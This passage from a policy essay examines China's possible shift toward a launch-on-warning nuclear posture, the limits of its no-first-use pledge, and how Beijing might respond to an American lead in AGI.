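China used to say that a country able to retaliate after an attack had no need of early warning. Cheng finds that China has probably started to move away from this position. A 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science describes launch on warning as an option. A 2015 white paper promised better early warning, and between 2016 and 2020 engineers at the missile force's university published articles on how to build and evaluate an early-warning system.

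China then acquired equipment to detect an attack early. It has large warning radars at five known sites as well as its satellites. The U.S. Defense Department says the satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and that an alert takes three to four minutes. Since such a missile needs about half an hour to arrive from the United States, leaders might have 20 minutes or more to decide. They would have much less time if the missile came from a submarine. In September 2024 China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first test over the ocean in 44 years. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst, suggested that the test may have been practice for a launch on warning.

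A 2020 edition of the textbook, which Cheng cites as evidence, leaves out early warning counterstrike and requires only high alert and a quick response to orders. Cheng takes this to mean that China wants to be able to fire before the enemy's warheads land without committing itself to do so. But the editors might have left it out because they doubted the idea, which could count against Cheng's argument.

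Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, are more cautious. They conclude that China has everything a basic version of the posture requires: sensors, missiles on alert and a command system that can pass on orders fast enough. But they do not think the PLA has made the shift yet. This is compatible with Cheng's view that China is "likely adopting" the posture, since a military can have these capabilities for years before its leaders agree to rely on them.

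Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, examine what would stop a false alarm. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack. China has both kinds, but its engineers are working on programs that merge all the data into one assessment, and several Chinese analysts hope AI will separate real alarms from false ones. If each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both would give one on the same day about once every 2,700 years. A merged program that let a strong signal from one sensor outweigh the absence of a signal from the other could raise a false alarm about every 500 days.

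Richter and Tom admit they cannot tell whether China also requires separate confirmation, but the signs are not encouraging. A study of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found that the main worry in them was missing a real attack. A senior missile-force researcher won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. China's latest response to vulnerability may therefore reduce the risk of a disarming strike while making an accidental war more likely.

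### The limits of no first use

Cheng finds that China's writings and training still follow its no-first-use policy. Its missile crews practise firing from contaminated ground after an enemy nuclear strike. The main signs of change are drills at high alert and a few warheads that now seem to be mounted on missiles. Cheng cites an estimate of 24 such warheads for 2024, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates about 34 for January 2026. Both changes would also help a country that meant only to retaliate.

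In 2013 China's defence white paper omitted its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and some American analysts mistakenly thought China was preparing to abandon it. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, replied that the paper simply had a different format, and later white papers restored the pledge.

A minority in China wants to drop or loosen the country's no-first-use pledge. They argue that the pledge has not stopped Washington from trying to contain China and would leave China passive in a war over Taiwan. Defenders of the pledge answer that Russia gave up its own in 1993 and still could not prevent NATO from expanding. They also doubt that threatening first use would keep the United States, which has far more nuclear weapons, out of such a war.

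A 2004 textbook for the missile force comes closest to making an exception to China's no-first-use policy. It lists situations in which China might "lower the threshold" of nuclear deterrence, including conventional attacks on nuclear plants or big cities, an invasion, and threats to the regime. It recommends nuclear threats in these cases but repeats that China will not strike first. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist, thinks the passage may be a bluff to discourage conventional attacks.

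Cheng concludes that Chinese leaders would probably consider abandoning their no-first-use pledge if they faced an existential threat. Song Minghang, a master's student in Shanghai whom Cheng quotes, says any country would do whatever it must to survive. But Song also analysed a hypothetical Chinese first strike on the United States, found that American defences would stop all but a few missiles, and recommended keeping the pledge. If AGI strengthened those defences, Chinese leaders would be more afraid, but striking first would also be less useful.

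An American lead in AGI would not by itself match most of the situations on the 2004 list, because they involve an attack or an invasion. It could count as a threat to the regime only if Chinese leaders believed that Washington would use it to overthrow them, and even then there would be no clear point at which the danger became intolerable. But an American use of AGI to shut down China's nuclear command during a war could easily fit the list. The Defense Department thinks Beijing might consider a nuclear response to any attack that endangered its nuclear forces or command, whatever the weapon.

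Because the pledge covers only nuclear weapons, it is evidence only about the most extreme form of escalation.

### How well the precedent fits AGI

China's history gives some reason to expect restraint. When Reagan announced a technology that might neutralize China's deterrent, its leaders responded with research and diplomacy. China's nuclear force was also weak when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996 and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but China did not respond with force against Americans in either case.

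But the long absence of a preventive attack is weaker evidence than the number of years suggests. If something has never happened in n trials, a simple statistical rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1/(n + 2). If each of the 62 years since 1964 counts as a separate trial, the chance for next year is 1 in 64. If the whole period since 2011 counts as the only trial, because China saw the country best able to disarm it as its main enemy only in that period, the chance for the next such period is 1 in 3. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but the gap between them shows that the record can prove little on its own.

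China also had fewer ways to attack in the past. In 1984 it had no hackers who could get into an American laboratory and no conventional weapon that could hit American territory from China. It has since built a large force of military hackers, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The Defense Department says China now fields a conventional version of the DF-27, whose range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres is enough to reach Alaska or Hawaii but not a data centre in Virginia or Texas. Now that China's leaders have some good options, they might not hold back as they did before.

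The earlier threat also grew slowly enough for China to respond by building up its nuclear forces. Thirteen years passed between the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty and the decisions of 2015. Digging in the deserts began five years later, and it took about five more years for China to load over 100 of the silos, according to the Defense Department. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build the means for a disarming strike in two to five years. China might not be able to build up its forces quickly enough to counter such a rival.

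But China could move faster now. A CNN investigation cited by Kristensen's team found that China's missile plants and related sites had grown by 21 million square feet, about two square kilometres, since 2020. China also starts with more than twice as many warheads as it had in 2019. If an American lead developed over ten years, China would probably respond in the same way again, and it might do so even if the lead developed over five.

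China would be most likely to break with this precedent if the United States gained its AI lead suddenly and used it to make demands, for instance over Taiwan. China could fix every earlier weakness by building something itself, such as mobile launchers, tunnels or more missiles. If officers told Xi that no number of missiles would restore China's ability to retaliate, and hackers told him that they could cripple the American AI project without leaving proof, he would face a choice that no earlier Chinese leader had to make, with fewer independent experts around him than his predecessors had.
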